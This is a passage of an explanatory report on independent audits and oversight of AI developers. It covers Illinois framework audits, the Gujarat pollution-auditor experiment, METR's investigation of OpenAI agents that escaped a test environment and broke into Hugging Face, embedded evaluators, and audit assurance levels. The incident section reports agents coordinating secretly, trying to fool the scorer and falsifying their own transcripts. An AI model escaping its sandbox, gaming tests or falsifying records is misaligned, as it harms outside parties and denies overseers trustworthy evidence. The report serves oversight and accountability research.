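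According to Homewood and colleagues, the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommended that companies assess whether they would adhere to their own frameworks. An outsider would learn less from such a self-assessment than from a third-party review. The draft also dates from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of the finished code's provisions for outside evaluators.

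### Whether inspection weakens the promises

A company risks little by breaking a promise if nobody checks. The Illinois law requires a developer to comply with its framework and bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Without an audit, the attorney general would often learn of a violation only after a leak or an accident. An audit finding that the developer skipped its tests before a release gives the state something specific to act on.

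The same law gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that makes five loose promises has fewer ways to break them than one that makes 60 precise ones, even if the second developer is much safer. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review of very vague commitments could become a box-ticking exercise.

In the invented example of a control inspection, coverage was 0.3 and a clean report left a 23.8% chance of a serious weakness. If developers responded to inspections by deleting promises until coverage fell to 0.15, without making their models any safer or more dangerous, that chance would rise to 27%. The number of developers with clean reports would also rise, from 919 to about 960 in every 1,000, so anyone counting clean reports would think the industry had improved.

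The frameworks contain plenty of vague language, but inspection is probably not the cause. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, described its risk thresholds as "speculative". Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that it expected its security measures to "evolve substantially", without naming what would prompt a change. Both wordings are older than the Illinois law. They may reflect real uncertainty about a young technology, and a company that wrote overly precise rules might have to follow bad ones.

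Two versions of Anthropic's policy allow a limited comparison of how wording affects what an inspector can check. The 2025 version quoted by Homewood and colleagues said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Because "may" made this optional, no inspector could find that Anthropic had broken it. By 2026 Anthropic had committed to a full external review of certain heavily redacted risk reports, and an inspector can check whether the review took place.

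This is one clause at a company that had volunteered for compliance reviews, so it is weak evidence of how reluctant companies will respond to compulsory ones. A developer can also make its promise to be reviewed stricter while loosening the promises that the reviewer will check. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that Illinois passed its law despite fierce lobbying by technology companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. The companies that opposed the audits may have more reason to promise little in their frameworks.

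Homewood and colleagues suggest writing commitments in an if-then form. For example, a company that now says it may consult experts would state which test result obliges it to do so. They also want reviewers to list the commitments that were too vague to check. Publishing this list would make vague commitments embarrassing for the company, and it would not require the reviewer to judge whether the framework was adequate.

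The Illinois law requires developers to cover all ten subjects in their frameworks, but lets them describe their approach to each in general terms. When they make a material change to a framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which will help outsiders notice when developers weaken a promise. Developers also have until January 2028 to decide how much to promise in the frameworks that the first auditors will read.

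## Gujarat's pollution auditors: changing who chooses and pays the reviewer

Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. American audit firms also usually chose their own peer reviewers, and often replaced those who had criticised them. But researchers can't use the accounting records to separate the effect of letting firms choose their reviewers from differences between the firms.

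A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided that problem. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly divided factories into two groups. One group kept hiring its own pollution auditors, while the other had to accept auditors the researchers assigned. Independent teams then measured the pollution again. Auditors in both groups had to measure listed pollutants that the law limits, a task much closer to a control inspection than to a broad review.

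### Auditors hired by the factories

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, a non-profit that funds evaluations of public programmes, helped pay for the experiment. The state's High Court responded to the lawsuit by requiring yearly outside audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board regulated about 20,000 factories and had too few staff to inspect them all, so it had little direct knowledge of most of them.

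The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. No team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certification.

But the factory still picked the auditor and agreed the fee. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $500), while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. A longer report on the project, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit businesses because they could not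 produce accurate reports at a profit.

The readings reported by auditors whom the factories hired clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. For suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gas, the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors placed 73% of readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit, and only 7% above it. Independent teams found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit, so the clustering did not come from factories cleaning up just enough to comply. The teams also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Auditors have no reason to hide a very clean chimney, so some had probably written down a safe-looking number without measuring anything.

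### The four changes

The experiment ran through 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. About nine in ten were textile factories. The researchers put 233 of the 473 factories under a new system and left 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, and the factory had to use that auditor. It could no longer look for a lenient one or dismiss one who reported too much, so a reputation for leniency no longer brought an auditor more work.

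The money came from a central fund that the researchers had raised. In the first year, auditors earned a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they found. This was nearly twice the usual price and covered the cost of the work with a small profit.

Staff from engineering colleges also repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places by the same methods. Auditors knew how likely a repeat visit was, but in the first year the researchers set no penalty for readings that poorly matched the repeat ones.

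In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, which the researchers measured by comparing each auditor's readings with the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500. Average pay remained 45,000.

### What the auditors reported

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the factories audited under the old system. Auditors had no warning of these visits, and the results did not affect their pay. The table compares the two systems across eight air and water pollutants, using approximate figures calculated from the published estimates.

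| | Factory hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the repeat measurements | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |
| Chance that a reading reported as legal was over the limit | 34% | 8% |

The third row corresponds to q in the earlier model, the probability that outsiders learn of a weakness. The new system raised it from about 35% to 86% without changing what the auditors had to examine. The last two rows assume that auditors never reported a reading within the legal limit as a violation. If they sometimes did, they missed more violations than the table shows.

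False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not disappear. For particulate matter, auditors under the new system still reported 39% of readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in 2010. Comparing each firm's work under the two systems helps test whether the new system's results came from its higher pay attracting better auditors. The same firm reported readings as legal 18 percentage points less often at factories it had been assigned than at factories that had hired it. Duflo and colleagues also compared these firms' reported pollution levels with the repeat measurements. By that measure, the difference between the systems was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

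Around 30% of the factories filed no audit report in a given year, even though they could be closed for not filing. The share was similar in both groups, and adjusting for it changed the main results little. There were signs that the dirtiest factories under the old system were among those that didn't file, and changing how auditors are paid can't reveal anything about factories that avoid the audit.

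### Whether the factories became cleaner

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system (a standard deviation is a unit based on how widely readings vary). J-PAL, the research centre to which the researchers belong, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

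The average fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think the high readings were genuine. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

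The dirtiest factories improved most, but the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This is probably because a truthful audit report exposed mainly the worst polluters to severe penalties. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

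A second experiment ran alongside the first and tested whether more frequent inspection alone would reduce pollution. Retired board staff helped raise the number of government inspections at some factories from about two a year to four. According to preliminary results in the longer report by Duflo and colleagues, auditors and officials cited these factories for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The estimated fall was about 0.1 standard deviations, so a modest benefit is still possible. The researchers thought that too many steps separated inspection from punishment for extra visits to have much effect.

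### Which change made the difference

Because all the changes applied to the same factories, the experiment shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately.

There is some weaker evidence about two of them. When the accuracy bonus began in 2010, reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old one, interrupting a steady decline. But something else could have changed at the start of that year. Tentative evidence also suggests that the repeat measurements mattered. At factories under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after a recent repeat visit to one of their clients, perhaps because they realised somebody might check their work there too.

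Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. An auditor whom nobody checks can keep a higher fee and still invent the readings, or take a bribe from the factory. Checks do little if a lenient auditor still gets more clients than a strict one. And an assigned auditor may skip the sampling if the fee doesn't cover it. These arguments are persuasive, but they come from economic reasoning, not from the experiment's results. The researchers also warn that the gains might shrink over time, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

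### What became of the reform

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements in 2012, but they needed the High Court's consent and did not act until 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and J-PAL says this leaves auditors and officials no discretion over who audits whom. Factories pay a fixed price for the audit.

However, 3ie found that the board had still not introduced on-site repeat measurements by 2019. Officials reviewed the auditors' reports instead, which is a poor way to catch an invented reading. Without repeat measurements, the board also had no basis for paying the accuracy bonus used in the experiment. Gujarat had therefore adopted an untested version of the reform, and neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives figures on the accuracy of audits since then. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the scheme and did not adopt it.

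In August 2025 the Indian government issued national rules for environmental audits. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that auditors will be assigned projects at random and may not have financial or family ties to them. But Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and that companies can also hire auditors to check their compliance. According to LiveLaw's *Green Audits*, if an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails.

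Which agency runs the scheme also matters. Debadityo Sinha, who leads work on climate and ecosystems at Vidhi Legal, told Mongabay India that the agency could yield to pressure from industry or government if it was not independent. The job went to the National Productivity Council, which Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit* describes as an autonomous body under the commerce ministry.

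### Choosing and paying reviewers of AI developers

AI developers mostly choose their own reviewers. Their contracts with reviewers who get deep access are usually confidential, so outsiders can rarely compare the fee with the cost of doing the work properly. In Gujarat, that comparison revealed audits priced below the cost of doing them properly.

Random assignment would be the hardest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. The experiment could draw on dozens of certified firms that all did the same job. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists six private organisations that evaluate AI models: Apollo Research, Faculty, Gray Swan AI, Haize Labs, METR and VirtueAI. There are probably more by now, but not all of them can review every subject. METR, for instance, has said it lacks expertise in biology and cybersecurity. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI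 own shares in the companies they would review, a conflict of interest that reduces the pool further.

If only two or three reviewers are qualified, a regulator could appoint one directly. The developer would still not choose its reviewer, but the regulator's preferences would matter more. Appointments might also have to last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex work such as financial auditing, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. A developer's training systems are probably at least as hard to learn.

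Central payment can work even with a small pool of reviewers. A levy on public companies already pays for the PCAOB's inspections of American audit firms, and a levy on AI developers could work the same way. But developers can also influence reviewers by controlling their access. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates but still depends on them for access. A Gujarat factory in the experiment had to use the auditor it was assigned. An AI reviewer paid from a central fund would need a similar right of access, or the developer could still favour lenient reviewers by deciding whom to admit.

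Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 are more modest. *Audit Cards* (2025) is a checklist of facts to publish about an AI audit, including how the auditors were selected, whether there was an open call and whether the developer had paid them before. Brundage and colleagues write that AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. They recommend public registers of such conflicts, limits on selling other services to audited companies, and a waiting period before staff can move between an auditor and a company it audits.

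Brundage and colleagues also discuss limiting how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, but warn that thresholds of 10% or 15% might be unworkable because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies that signed the White House accord would get at least a sixth of its income (16.7%) from one of them, so it could stay under either limit only by finding other work.

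With these measures, outsiders would know more about a reviewer's incentives, but the developer could still choose and pay the reviewer. Gujarat's original system also had rules on qualifications, rotation and workload, and its auditors still reported only about a third of violations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI proposals because Gujarat's safeguards did not include publishing the terms of each audit, a step that Brundage and colleagues think may improve quality. Still, Gujarat's record is a reason not to expect much from safeguards that leave the reviewer dependent on the company for its next contract.

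Repeat checks work only when two people can measure the same thing separately and expect to agree. Some parts of an AI review meet this condition, such as comparing test dates with release dates or checking whether a filter is running. A second evaluator can also rerun a test on the same version of a model, but agreement between the two results may be harder to interpret. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied enormously depending on how METR counted cheating, and repeating the runs would not have shown which figure was right.

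Broad reviews are harder still, because two careful experts can honestly disagree about whether a safety argument is sound. An accuracy bonus based on a second opinion could even do harm, because a reviewer would earn more by predicting what a colleague would write and might leave out the unusual objections that make a broad review worth having.

Planted faults, like those the *BMJ* used to test its reviewers, would avoid this. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that proposes a similar test, in which whoever employs an inspector changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. They considered repeat measurements a good substitute in Gujarat, where pollution varies without anyone changing it. Planted faults may work better in a broad review of an AI developer, where there is often no measurement to repeat. A central fund could pay reviewers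 partly by the share of planted faults they found, provided the faults varied enough that reviewers couldn't learn to look only for them.

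## Outside investigators after the Hugging Face incident, and evaluators placed inside companies

Like a test that plants faults for reviewers to find, an incident investigation starts from a known failure, but the failure is real. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment while OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents, which ran on those models, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

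### The seven questions

At the end of July, OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, into its offices to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions the investigators agreed on with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour.

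Under the agreement, the investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. They covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their records dated from 7 July or later.

METR had published a more ambitious plan for such investigations the day before the agreement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the plan included tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

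METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The investigators questioned nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI had also restricted access to the internal research model behind most of the attack, so the investigators could not run it.

### How more records changed the findings

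The investigators were originally supposed to spend two days at OpenAI. They first received about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and then about 200 more. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know what was missing.

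OpenAI invited the investigators back for two more days, and they used a copy of the agents' improvised message board to check how much activity was missing from their transcripts. They searched the transcripts for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack and found only three of the agents. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

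On a third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators could now trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in the set, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7% on the share of messages written by agents outside it. Because many transcripts had gaps, METR estimated that it could see a little over 90% of the activity.

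The extra records changed the report's findings. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had managed to falsify parts of their own transcripts, so a report written after the planned two days would have omitted this. The investigators could also measure how much of the evidence they had seen, which few reviewers can do, and that measurement helped persuade the company to hand over the rest.

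The three investigators had the records, but many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they relied on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, their analysis did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Using a model from another company would have avoided this conflict of interest, though OpenAI might have refused to let it read the transcripts.

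### What the investigators concluded

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but ethical doubts rarely stopped them. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to do so.

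About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The ones the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, apparently meant to fool the test's automated scorer. The investigators could not rule out that some falsification was subtler, or that agents had deleted messages from the board. They also did not know why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private version of the report had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and removed some context about how the main model was trained. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

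After feedback from OpenAI, METR corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. These edits went further than those in its earlier reviews, where it had reported no change to its tone. METR explained that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. METR said these concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

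That admission is candid, but outsiders can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. A reader commenting under the online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US agency investigating air crashes has.

### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its report on the same day, 26 August. It ran to 37 pages and the outside report to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had seen METR's text and drew on it, though METR had not seen OpenAI's. Both relied on OpenAI's records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between fully separate investigations would be.

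| Subject | METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models involved | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | The same two models, with the internal one mainly responsible |
| Impossible test tasks | They pushed agents to look for ways to cheat | No model had ever solved 22% of the tasks, which accounted for 93% of those discussed on the board |
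| Main motive for the attack | To learn how the scorer worked | To find solutions to the tasks |
| Falsified records | False entries in about 7% of transcripts | No observed attempt affected the logs that its graders or monitors see |
| Events before 7 July | Mostly out of scope | Warning signs from May onwards |

The disagreement about motive is partly about emphasis. METR's AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%, but the investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the answers more securely may stop an agent that wants to copy them, but an agent that wants to fool the scorer also has a reason to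 tamper with the evidence.

The statements about falsified records are harder to reconcile. Both could be true if the agents produced false outputs and the unaltered logs recorded them accurately. But a monitor reading those logs could still be misled, so OpenAI's statement is less reassuring than it sounds.

OpenAI's report also covered causes, which the investigators had agreed not to examine. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, and that this behaviour became more common during at least one training run. Based on preliminary experiments, OpenAI also reported that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. METR thought one of these safeguards would probably have blocked many of those actions, but had not tested this. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI's report for quoting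 almost none of the models' reasoning, which makes its account of their motives difficult to check.

### How an investigation differs from a routine review

A routine reviewer has to decide where a weakness might be, and may look in the wrong place. An investigator starts with a known failure, so the investigation will cover it. She can also test an explanation against what happened and ask for more records if the ones she has don't account for it, as METR did when it could not find who wrote the messages. A routine reviewer who finds nothing wrong usually has no unexplained event to prompt further requests.

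But investigators learn little about failures that nobody noticed. If a company had 20 serious failures and noticed two, flawless investigations of both would explain only a tenth of the problem. Those two would probably be atypical, since people tend to notice failures that cause a commotion. Hugging Face found the intrusion and announced it, and the agents that attacked it made little effort to hide from people. If a model quietly did poor safety research, people might never have a reason to call in investigators.

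An investigation can still help people find similar failures. Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it searched the records of earlier training runs and found other agents that had improvised ways to communicate or broken into parts of their test environments. This kind of search works best for problems similar to the one already found.

### Earlier warnings

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June, was probably the closest public warning. It reported that Sol cheated and tried to hide evidence, but it did not identify the weakness that let agents escape OpenAI's test environment. It also covered a model that OpenAI was about to release, not the internal model that did most of the damage.

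The warnings inside the company were more specific. OpenAI reports that around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a cyber test whose agents were again using a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out a software service shared by the tests. Responders found that agents had taken control of it, shut it down and made fixes. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, four days before agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

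These events are easier to connect now that the outcome is known. The staff who saw them had other alerts to deal with, and outsiders don't know how many similar alerts led to no incident. OpenAI also acted on the most serious warning before the attack, though its fixes were not enough. It accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

One criticism does not depend on hindsight, because the company already had the information. Some staff knew about the message board in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know it existed or understand its importance.

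### The plan for embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is someone from an outside organisation who works inside an AI company with continuing access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, but OpenAI's timeline supports this argument. An evaluator with access to internal discussions might have heard about the message boards six weeks before the attack, though she might not have understood their importance, since OpenAI's own leaders did not.

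Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026. OpenAI agreed within days, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

Two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said it redacts confidential information.

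In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, Anthropic named its first partner: Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, which would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

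On 15 October Anthropic announced the appointment of six METR employees. As Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes, the company has three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None |
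| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

METR's team at Anthropic has office space, company computers and internal tools, but no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic may share details of a model's architecture when the stakes justify it. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

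SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio has expertise that METR lacks, but it also has the weakest right to publish of the evaluators, even though it is examining the area where Anthropic's bioweapon filters failed.

OpenAI had still not presented its own plan by mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It reached an agreement with four outside organisations in November.

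These arrangements have produced few public results. As of late November, METR had not identified any report in its list of publications as the work of its embedded team at Anthropic, and Anthropic described METR's November reviews as separate from the embedding. The closest evidence comes from two three-week stays. In one, a METR employee attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March. In October, METR reported similar results from the other, at OpenAI, where one of its employees worked with someone from Redwood Research. People who can see how a company's monitoring works can evidently find weaknesses that tests of a model would miss, but two exercises don't show what a permanent team would find or be able to publish.

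### Access and dependence

The Hugging Face investigators could see most of the evidence only after OpenAI had invited them back twice. Continuing access would solve that problem. An evaluator already inside a company can follow a question for months, watch a model during training and notice when the company's account of its work changes.

Evaluators may become reluctant to criticise the company that gives them access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR's account of the Hugging Face investigation supports her. METR worked unpaid for only six days, yet concern about future access affected how it wrote its report. Evaluators placed permanently inside a company have more to lose.

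Suppose that, in the earlier example of a broad review, working inside the company doubled the detection rate from 0.4 to 0.8, but evaluators' caution halved the disclosure rate from 0.8 to 0.4. The chance of a weakness becoming public would stay at 25.6%. Of the 300 weak developers, embedded evaluators would notice the weakness in 192 and publish it for 77. The other 115 cases would be known only to the evaluators and the company, compared with 19 under the ordinary review.

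Funding is less of a threat to METR's independence than to Accenture's. METR announced in August that its donors had committed about $71 million in six months. Anthropic pays Accenture, though Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial independence from the developer among the things an evaluator needs. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on one client, but it also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI.

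Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it accepts the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that AI developers choose their evaluators, while a bank can't choose its regulator or remove the examiners. This is why the evaluators' open letter in September asked for protection from retaliation.

The tiers could create a similar pressure. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after its current review. A trial period is a reasonable way to test whether an organisation can keep secrets, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by stating in advance what an evaluator must do to move up a tier, and by leaving the content of the evaluator's findings out of the decision.

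Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising embedded evaluation around developers' specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to confirm or disprove and then report on publicly. A company would find it harder to dismiss a finding about its own claim as a matter of opinion, and outsiders could see which claims the evaluator had checked. But before July, no company would have thought to claim that its test agents could not talk to one another through a shared software service, so embedded evaluators would also need time to investigate things nobody had made claims about.

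## A proposal for levels of assurance in frontier AI audits

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a kind of audit in which the auditor would verify an AI developer's claims about safety and security, much as a control inspector does, and also look for problems the developer has made no claims about. The auditor would evaluate the developer's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. She could choose her own tests and pass marks and change the scope during the audit, which would give her much of the freedom of a broad review.

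Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to work on policy at OpenAI. In the same month he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that argues for outside audits of the leading developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that it covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused serious harm.

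The proposal calls for auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the developer. A company may guard its best-known product well but give a customer another version with weaker safeguards. It may switch on a new tool or loosen a filter the week after the audit. Or it may secure the public product but not the servers that hold the model, so that a thief could copy the model without its safeguards. Brundage made the same case for auditing organisations in April, in the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). The Hugging Face attack three months later supports his argument, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

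### The four levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The grades, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs), run from 1 to 4. At each higher level, the auditor sees more, usually spends longer on the audit and relies less on the company's word.

At **AAL-1**, which provides limited assurance, a small team examines one system. The team can query several versions of the model, switch the filters on and off, and read the model's written reasoning. The company supplies an organisation chart, an overview of its safeguards and written statements about training, and the team interviews key staff. The team can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. But it mostly trusts the company's statements, so it would probably not catch a developer that lied about its training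 or did not disclose another system.

At **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)**, auditors see some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and details of past incidents. They rerun some of the company's own tests, trace how it reached particular release decisions, and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. This can expose carelessness, cherry-picked results, and rules that staff ignore. The auditors still assume that what they sampled is typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

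That assumption can determine whether an auditor has any chance of finding a problem. Suppose a company runs 20 systems, one of them badly protected, and the auditor examines five chosen at random from the company's list. If the list includes all 20, she has a 25% chance of examining the badly protected one. If the company leaves that system off, she won't find it even if she examines the other 19.

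At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, several accredited auditors work with the company for years and can examine any system, process or decision. They have the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the training data and continuing access to internal messages about safety. They also track the use of computing power, so a large secret training run would show up as unexplained computing time. Someone other than the developer has to pay them. Auditors at this level should catch most concealment, but a company could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with others.

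**AAL-4, very high assurance.** Brundage and colleagues base this level on the verification of arms control treaties, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to trust each other's compliance with shared safety standards. Separate teams make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. These measures are meant to catch even fairly small hidden training runs by a well-resourced developer that intends to cheat, though an entirely new method of evasion might still work.

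| Level | Typical length | Chance of catching a developer that lies | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Low | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Low outside the areas sampled | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | High, except for very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
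| AAL-4 | Continuous | Very high | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume large investments in new methods. Brundage and colleagues say that with the methods of early 2026, AAL-3 is very difficult to achieve and AAL-4 is infeasible.

### Why start with the lower levels

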